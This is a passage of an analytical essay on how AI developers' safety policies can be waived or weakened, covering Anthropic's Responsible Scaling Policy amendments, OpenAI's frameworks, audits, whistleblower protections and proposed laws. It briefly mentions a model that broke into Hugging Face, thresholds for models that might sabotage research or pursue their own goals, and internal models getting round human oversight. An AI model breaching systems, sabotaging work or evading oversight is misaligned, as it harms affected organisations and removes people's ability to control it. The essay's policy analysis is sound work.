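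The company can avoid this by granting one waiver for the whole class of simple jobs. The waiver should state which models it covers and when it expires. It would then not cover a more capable model, and a person would have to decide again whether the work was still low-risk. Under OpenAI's old division between risky and ordinary work, nobody had to make that decision about the model that broke into Hugging Face.

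## Lowering the minimum by rewriting the policy

Requiring a signature for every shortcut works only as long as the company doesn't weaken its rules. If the invented company lowers the filter's required score from 99 to 90 on Wednesday, a score between the two will pass on Thursday, and the log will contain no exception.

Anyone who can change a rule quickly can in practice waive it. Suppose the policy forbids all waivers but lets the chief executive amend it with the consent of one friendly director. He can get around the ban by phoning that director. If an amendment takes six months, the ban holds for every launch he has planned for those six months. How firm a safety minimum is therefore depends on how long an amendment takes, who has to agree to it and who finds out.

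### Who can change the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 3.4 (2026), in force from 8 July, the company publishes a new text on or before the day it takes effect. In 2025 Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. The difference is small, but Anthropic may now announce a weaker rule and apply it on the same day.

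OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 gives the company 30 days to publish a material change, the same limit as in Californian law. But OpenAI decides which changes are material, and the framework doesn't commit it to publishing the others. OpenAI lets more people propose an amendment than Anthropic does, which could help a safety group that wants a stricter rule.

### A narrower promise about insiders

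Anthropic made one of its least noticeable changes in a footnote. Its stricter set of protections, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), applies to models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass harm. Both the March and May 2025 versions of the policy list "internal employees" among those Anthropic must stop from stealing the weights of these models.

The March version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised in a footnote to mitigate "most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May Anthropic changed the footnote to cover only "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people who neither have nor can request access, even temporary, to the systems that process the model weights. The policy therefore no longer covered an engineer who works with the weights every day and decides to sell a copy.

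Anthropic first activated ASL-3 that same month. Its policy of 14 May still described the weaker ASL-2 as the default for all its models, so the activation came at most 17 days after the edit.

Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the danger from weapons advice comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they are more likely to get one by bypassing the safeguards on the public version than through a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is reasonable, although one thief who published the weights would give everybody a model without safeguards. If Anthropic had already met the March wording, it would have gained little by changing it in May. The timing therefore suggests that it had not met it, but outsiders can't confirm this.

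### From a pause to a set of conditions

In the 2025 policy, Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented" that security. If no temporary protection was good enough for a model already in use, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights.

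This minimum was never quite absolute. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, and the policy contained the escape clause about competitors described earlier. But when Anthropic was unsure whether a model had reached a threshold, it had to act as though the model had.

Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026. Under the July text, Anthropic promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

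- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It then delays until its own protections are at least as good.

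Neither situation applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the case Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. In 2025, Anthropic had to add protections when it lacked evidence, but now it has no duty to delay when it lacks evidence about competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

Besides its main argument, that a careful developer who stops alone may just hand the lead to others, Anthropic said in its announcement of version 3.0 that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before it ended.

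Anthropic also thought that some of the later protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept its commitment by defining the later safety levels loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

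According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Critics object to this, including the blogger thezvi, who writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He adds that because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, readers have to treat it as a plan and decide whether they trust the company.

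In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that Nathan Calvin, another critic, listed the loss of the commitment to slow or stop among several reasons to doubt Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. These are evidence of good intentions, but Calvin's complaint was that nothing now obliges Anthropic to act on them.

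### Moving the thresholds

Anthropic changed which capabilities count as dangerous as well as the requirements they trigger. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher required ASL-3 security and a written argument about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, then replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

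The July 2026 version has no entry-level threshold. Its threshold is met only if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly caused much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic kept a separate threshold for models that could sabotage its work, but for those models it promises mainly to report on the risk.

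Anthropic also redefined the doubling. In February the term meant compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the progress of AI systems, not the productivity of researchers. By July Anthropic was comparing the current pace with both the fastest extended progress it had seen without much help from AI and the pace it would expect without such help.

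Suppose, for example, that models gained 10 points a year on some index between 2018 and 2024, and 14 points a year during the fastest stretch. They now gain 22 points a year with AI tools and would gain 9 without them. On the natural reading of the February wording, the threshold is 20, so Anthropic has passed it. The July wording raises the threshold to 28.

Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch AI progress that speeds itself up. If AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same pace. The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic drew it when its own pace was close to the threshold.

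Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. In 2025 the test was whether a model could help biologists with new doctorates approximate a world-class state weapons team. Now it is whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. It is hard to say which threshold a model would reach first, so an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic raised or lowered it.

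### What Anthropic triggered in November 2026

Just before Anthropic's stock market listing, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Swedish news item *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026). Anthropic had described something milder to investors than the emergency brake this suggests.

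*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress. On 10 November it wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

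METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That interval is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below the threshold of two. Anthropic chose the more cautious answer by counting the progress it expected as well as the progress it had observed. The stricter July wording did not prevent it from doing so.

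The policy then required Anthropic to do the following:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- assess its models' behaviour systematically for signs of bad aims
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
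- publish its progress and findings, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic had already reached one of these goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding such weaknesses, almost three months early. The policy sets no deadlines for the other goals and does not require Anthropic to pause work while it finishes them. The policy would have required a delay only in the two situations listed above. One was if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same point, which would be hard to find while OpenAI is working towards an automated researcher. The other was if Anthropic had strong evidence that every competitor at or near that point had contained the risk, and its own protections were weaker than theirs.

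The 2025 policy measured progress differently, by growth in the computing power and efficiency behind training, but it also counted projected doublings. Under that policy, a similar finding would have required Anthropic, at a minimum, to have security that could prevent theft by states before it trained or deployed such a model. The February amendment therefore replaced a condition for continuing with a list of projects to carry out while continuing. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how long it would have had to stop under the old condition, because it had never fully defined the security standard that the condition referred to.

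Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November to publish within weeks the company's own analysis of where it stands against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's leaders chose to delay its next training run by six weeks, as announced on 30 November.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI can also weaken its safeguards without amending its *Preparedness Framework*, which allows this if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

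Relaxing a filter on the grounds that attackers will use a rival's weaker model anyway can still help them, because they can try both models. Suppose the rival's filter stops 60 of 100 attacks and OpenAI's stops 99. If the filters fail independently, an attacker who tries both models gets through at least one 40.6% of the time. If OpenAI relaxes its filter to stop only 70, his chance rises to 58%, even though OpenAI's filter is still better than the rival's. If every attack that beats OpenAI's filter also beats the rival's, his chance stays at 40%. OpenAI would need to know which case is closer to the truth before it could honestly say that it had met the condition about overall risk.

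The third condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level, and it should also require OpenAI to tighten them again if the rival improves. But safeguards could still weaken gradually. If five companies had the same clause, each could settle a little above the weakest, and the typical filter might fall from 99 to somewhere in the 60s without any company breaking its own rule.

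Anthropic's escape clause of 2025 was looser in some respects. It could apply when a rival was only about to reach a threshold, and it did not require Anthropic to stay ahead of the rival. It did require Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Version 3.4 has a stronger check. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its rivals are creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, which gives the Trust something close to a veto in this one situation. OpenAI's clause would be safer with a similar requirement.

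### Corrections and conveniences

Companies wrote their first thresholds with very little evidence. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, its models could do little more than chat. Some of its early rules were probably mistakes. In October 2024 it changed the interval between full tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods. A company that could never change such a rule would end up with worse tests.

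The objection is that companies tend to revise a rule when it begins to hurt them. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic committed to pause when the company was worth about $4 billion and removed the commitment when it was worth $380 billion. The post does not claim that the valuation caused the change, and it even accepts Anthropic's reasoning about competitors. Its concern is that the commitment did not survive once it became a disadvantage, although nobody had to lie.

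Honest revision can produce the same pattern. Suppose a company guesses ten thresholds, and five turn out too strict and five too lax. The company corrects four of the strict ones, because they block launches and people notice them, but only one of the lax ones, which block nothing. Every correction is an improvement, but together they weaken the policy.

Anthropic's record looks somewhat like this. It has tightened its policy several times, for instance by adding a threshold for weapons programmes in March 2025 and by giving the Trust more say over outside reviews in April 2026. But most of the additions concern reports and reviews, while the rules about when to stop have mostly weakened.

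The argument about acting alone is also hard to test. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop while careless ones set the pace, had not yet arisen. It gave up a definite commitment because of a forecast. The forecast may well be right, but a company could make a similar one about almost any burdensome rule at almost any time. This is a good reason for the process of weakening a rule to be slow, even at a company with sound motives.

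### Ways to slow an amendment

The table shows what five designs might have changed in two of Anthropic's amendments.

| Design | Insider footnote, May 2025 | End of the pause commitment, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' public notice | Anthropic announces the change by mid-April or starts ASL-3 under the March wording | Critics can object while the commitment still applies |
| Six months before a weaker rule takes effect | The March wording applies until mid-November 2025 | The commitment lasts until 24 August 2026 |
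| Approval by a body with no financial stake | The Trust can refuse; in fact the board only had to consult it | The same |
| No change while a decision is pending | The new wording applies only to later models | Models already in testing stay under the old policy |
| Public comparison of texts | No difference, because Anthropic published one | Readers see each old duty beside its replacement |

Giving notice of a change is the easiest of these measures to adopt. It would probably not have saved the commitment to pause, since Anthropic had thought about that change and defended it in public. It would have helped more with the footnote, because outside security experts could have asked what would happen if a thief published the weights.

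A delay does more, because it makes an amendment useless for the launch that prompted it. Six months would not have been long enough to affect the November finding, but a year would have kept the 2025 policy in force until February 2027. Two years, Kydland and Prescott's example, would have kept the policy and any mistakes in it in force until 2028. The delay should apply only to changes that weaken a rule, so that a company can tighten one immediately. The company might dispute whether a change weakens the policy, especially in a rewrite like version 3.0, which added reports but removed a reason to stop. Judging each requirement separately would avoid most of that argument.

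A ban on changes while a decision is pending might prevent a large developer from ever amending its policy, because it nearly always has some model in testing. It is better to tie each model to the version of the policy in force when its testing began. A company-wide assessment, like the one about doubled progress, also needs a fixed date. Anthropic revised that threshold on 8 July. METR later thought it plausible that the company had crossed it by 15 July, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this view.

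The value of the Trust's approval as a check depends on how independent the Trust is. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, but *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026) describes a structure in which the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters after the listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and that it looks more like a general governance body than a safety one. The Trust might have approved both changes, but somebody would have had to persuade people who gain nothing from a launch.

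Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its smaller policy revisions, including the insider footnote. Its policy page has none for version 3.0, the largest change, and the policy's change log covers that version in two sentences and a link. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up text would have been unreadable, but a table listing each old commitment with its replacement, or "none", would have been short and much more useful.

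Whichever design a company chooses must also protect the amendment procedure itself. Otherwise the chief executive can abolish the six-month delay and change the filter rule the next day.

Slow amendment is a problem when the old rule is wrong and the company needs to act. Suppose the invented company discovers that ten of the 100 attacks in its filter test are harmless, but its policy does not allow a weaker test for six months. If the rule allows overrides, the chief executive can sign one for each affected launch until the amendment takes effect, and the board can read his reasons each time. If the rule cannot be waived, the company has to wait or improve the filter so that it stops the harmless attacks too.

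## Staff reports, auditors and law as outside enforcement

A slow amendment procedure restrains a chief executive only if somebody notices when he ignores it. In the invented company, he can overrule the filter test, and he employs the engineers who keep the log. If an employee complains about Thursday's release, the complaint will probably go to a lawyer who reports to him. So somebody he does not control must be able to find out what happened, through an employee, an audit or a legal demand, and act on it.

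### Where a staff report goes

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, employees who suspected that the company had broken the policy could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic committed to tracking and investigating these reports, correcting any confirmed breach and documenting the correction. The officer regularly told the board about substantial cases and overall trends. If a report concerned the officer's own conduct, it went to one or more directors instead.

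Anthropic also promised to protect people who made reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

The weak point was that the officer who received reports also decided on releases jointly with the chief executive, so an employee who thought a release broke the policy would normally have reported it to someone who had approved it. The provision for reporting to the directors covered complaints about the officer but did not mention the chief executive. The officer also decided which cases were substantial enough to report to the board.

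OpenAI's staff can report suspected violations of the *Preparedness Framework* under a separate policy on raising concerns, which OpenAI published in October 2024. The policy offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. OpenAI promises to investigate reports, as Anthropic did, but the framework does not specify which ones must reach the board. OpenAI also lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of a safety incident.

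A ban on retaliation does little to protect employees if their contracts penalise them for speaking out. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms.

### What the law adds for staff

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief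 officers and directors on reports at least once a quarter. An officer accused in a report does not receive that briefing.

The head of testing in the invented company would qualify, but the engineer who runs the release program might not. California's general whistleblower law protects the engineer if she reports a suspected breach of the law. It may not protect her if she reports a release that is dangerous but legal.

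The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Anthropic's staff gained another protection when its shares began trading in November, because American law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. This could protect staff who report that the company misdescribed its safety practices to investors.

These laws mostly compensate people after they have suffered retaliation for speaking up. Someone who expects to spend two years in court to recover a lost salary may still keep quiet.

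### Why financial auditors expect managers to bypass controls

At the telecoms company WorldCom, internal auditors uncovered false accounting entries that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had not detected. In 2001 and early 2002 the finance chief had accountants record ordinary network costs as investments, which made profits look larger. The usual controls over invoices did not prevent this, because staff at headquarters changed the totals afterwards. Cynthia Cooper, who led the internal auditors, investigated even though the finance chief asked her to wait, and took the matter to the board's audit committee. In June 2002 WorldCom disclosed $3.8 billion of false entries.

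Auditors call this *management override*, meaning that senior managers bypass controls that bind everyone else. ISA 240, which auditors in many countries follow, and AS 2401, which applies to audits of companies listed in the United States, both cover it. Under both standards, auditors must treat override as a risk in every audit, even if they have trusted the managers for years, and must carry out certain tests however good the controls look. The reason given is that managers can always get round controls that otherwise work well, in ways nobody can predict.

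In one test, auditors check journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's accounts, for unusual ones. They look especially at the end of a reporting period, when managers know whether they will miss a target. For an AI release, the equivalents are late changes to test scores, the set of attacks, the filter's settings or the release gate. The auditor should take the list of changes from the software itself. If somebody deleted six attacks as "duplicates" shortly before the release, she should read all six to check that they were duplicates.

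Looking mainly at the days before a launch also lets a small team find more improper changes. Suppose a company makes 2,000 such changes in a quarter and ten are improper, eight of them among the 200 made just before a launch. An auditor who checks 100 changes at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one improper change if she picks from all 2,000, and over 99% if she picks only from the 200 late ones. Staff who know this could make their changes earlier, which is one reason the standards also require some tests that the company cannot predict.

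Auditors also examine managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Each estimate may be defensible, so auditors check whether they all lean the same way, and compare last year's estimates with what happened. A release review involves similar judgements, such as whether a partly useful answer about a pathogen counts as a successful attack. If twelve borderline judgements were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that eleven or more would favour release would be about 0.3%. Real judgements are not independent, so such a result does not prove bad faith, but it gives the auditor a reason to have someone else judge the same cases.

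Auditors ask for the business reason behind large transactions outside a company's normal activity. An auditor of an AI company could likewise ask for the business reason whenever a model reached users by an unusual route, such as a "research preview" for one big customer in the week that the general release failed its safety test.

Financial auditors have two advantages that AI auditors lack. They can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company holds, but usually nobody outside an AI company has a second copy of its test results. They also have detailed rules for deciding whether a company's accounts are wrong, while AI companies' safety standards are often vague.

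### How much an auditor has to see

An auditor can run these tests only with access to the company's internal records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors interview staff and see models' internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. They want audits to cover internal use and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as its released models. An auditor who tested only the finished filter would find that it scored 94, but would not learn that the chief executive had overruled anyone.

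The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for one system. The paper treats the first level as the best current practice and recommends it as a baseline. It recommends that the leading companies soon aim for the second, at which auditors see more private information, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole.

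Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. According to the paper, the third and fourth levels are technically and organisationally out of reach for now. So even a good AI audit today could miss an override that a chief executive is determined to conceal. Financial auditors can't rule out deception either, but they must look for it, and AI auditors could adopt that duty without waiting for better technology.

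Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If the auditor approved the filter in January and the company changed its settings in March, customers should stop relying on the January report. To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't seek out lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. It also proposes a body to oversee the auditors. Some of its authors work for organisations that could sell or conduct such audits, though that does not make the recommendations wrong.

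### What METR can see inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

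This is a large change from METR's earlier reviews. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Someone with an employee's access can come across a problem that a reviewer working from written answers would have to know to ask about.

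The team still can't see a few narrow categories of information, such as customer data, exchanges with lawyers and the architecture of the models, according to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture might leak, because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but says it will often share them when it matters enough. The worry has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

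The exclusion for lawyers could matter more for overrides. If the invented company claimed legal privilege for its meetings about failed checks, an evaluator on these terms might never see its reasons for overriding them. A company that wants evaluators to check its overrides should keep the factual record of them separate from legal advice.

METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can remove passages only in categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts went too far. Other evaluators have fewer rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch story, describes three tiers of evaluators and says METR was the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and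 need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish freely.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't remove them. Before the terms were public, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. He also quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

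The published terms address some of this. METR's right to publish makes it risky for Anthropic to hide a bad finding, and the embedded team keeps its work from colleagues at METR who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should not need Anthropic's money, though it needs Anthropic's permission to stay.

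Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. That seems right for a full audit, but it is less of a problem for a narrow job such as matching each release to its test results and overrides, particularly if the team focuses on launch weeks.

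thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but thinks the companies have fallen short of fully employee-like access, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

If the invented company had such evaluators, they could probably read the test report on Tuesday and the override on Wednesday, and later publish both, but they could not stop the release on Thursday.

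### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with very large amounts of computing power must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover certain topics, including the internal use of models, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risks.

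*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning for this approach. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify their claims. Legislators can write better rules later, when they have more evidence. New York has followed with a similar framework, the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315.

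The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a substantive minimum. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission can demand further safeguards, or restrict or withdraw a model. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which allows them to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Companies write their own criteria for that decision, but the Commission can disagree with them.

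| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| What a company may not waive | Publishing and following its own framework; reporting incidents | Much the same | Assessing and reducing systemic risks; reporting incidents; securing the model |
| Internal use | The framework must cover it, and the state receives regular summaries of the risks | Much the same | Limited, because the duties attach mainly to models on the market |
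| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, although a company must describe how it uses outside evaluators. The EU's Code generally calls for independent evaluation before release, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

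OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both California's and the EU's requirements. The framework applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get round human oversight. OpenAI commits to reassess the framework every 12 months and to prepare a plan to correct any departure from the EU's Code.

An early dispute over SB 53 shows how much enforcement can depend on a company's wording and interpretation of its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

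California sued over the breach of Hugging Face in November 2026, and the case may show how willing courts are to order changes at an AI company. But the suit came months after the breach, and none of these American laws gives an official the power to approve a model before its release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

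Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to empower an internal team to check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses these controls, and an independent board committee receives reports from both. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

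This would let the head of testing bypass the chief executive. It would not define what counts as an issue or whether a release must wait for a fix. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single test method and establishes no common auditor, so each company can choose its own. The companies said they would meet regularly to agree on standards, and acknowledged that turning the steps into law may make sense.

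### Anthropic's proposal for a legal minimum

Two months later, on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a requirement that safety keep pace with capability.

Under the rules Mathur describes, companies would have to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. No chief executive could waive this safety minimum, because someone outside the company would make the final decision.

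The speed limit is the most precise part: it would bar a new model with significantly greater capabilities from helping with research on its successors for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety work.

The wait would slow research by less than its full length, since researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose that a new model makes research *s* times as fast, and that building the next model takes longer than the waiting period *w*. During the wait the company does *w* days' work at the old speed, which would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model. The delay is therefore

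*w* − *w*/*s* = *w*·(1 − 1/*s*).

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule barely slows companies while models add little to research. It slows them most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei wants people to have more time. It is also easy to verify, since an auditor can compare the date training ended with the records of who used the model. People will still argue about which capabilities are "significantly greater" and which projects count as safety work.

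Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new rules. Without that liability, companies could end up doing no more than the law requires.

Critics attack the plan from opposite sides. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the view of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that the regulator would be a single point of failure. He complains that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off, and that established companies would write rules that keep others out. The first complaint deserves an answer. Checks used inside companies could also apply to the regulator, which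 would have to give written reasons by a deadline and let companies appeal. Applying the rules only to the largest developers would reduce the second problem, but a small company would face them just as it became a serious rival.

Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi supports the plan's direction but doubts that mandatory reports and audits would have "teeth", because a company could satisfy the letter of the law with a report that reveals little. The power to block a model would help, provided the regulator had its own evidence.

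Congress may not act soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, and if he vetoed a bill, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

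### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI argues that shared standards would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones.

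The proposal includes no figure for any threshold. According to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, it also does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Until somebody settles those questions, the proposal remains a non-binding plan for a common minimum.

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

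(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*.

A lower figure is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their perplexity figures hard to compare. Suppose two models both give a passage of 1,000 words a total probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰, so they predict it equally well. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's perplexity is 2³, or 8. If the other splits it into 1,500, its model's perplexity is 2², or 4. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a passage that none of their models had seen in training.

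OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. OpenAI has published its progress on the measure, but the figures come from internal code and outsiders can't check them. If a shared agreement set a perplexity threshold, an outside tester would need to measure it, and other tests would be needed to catch dangerous models with unremarkable perplexity.

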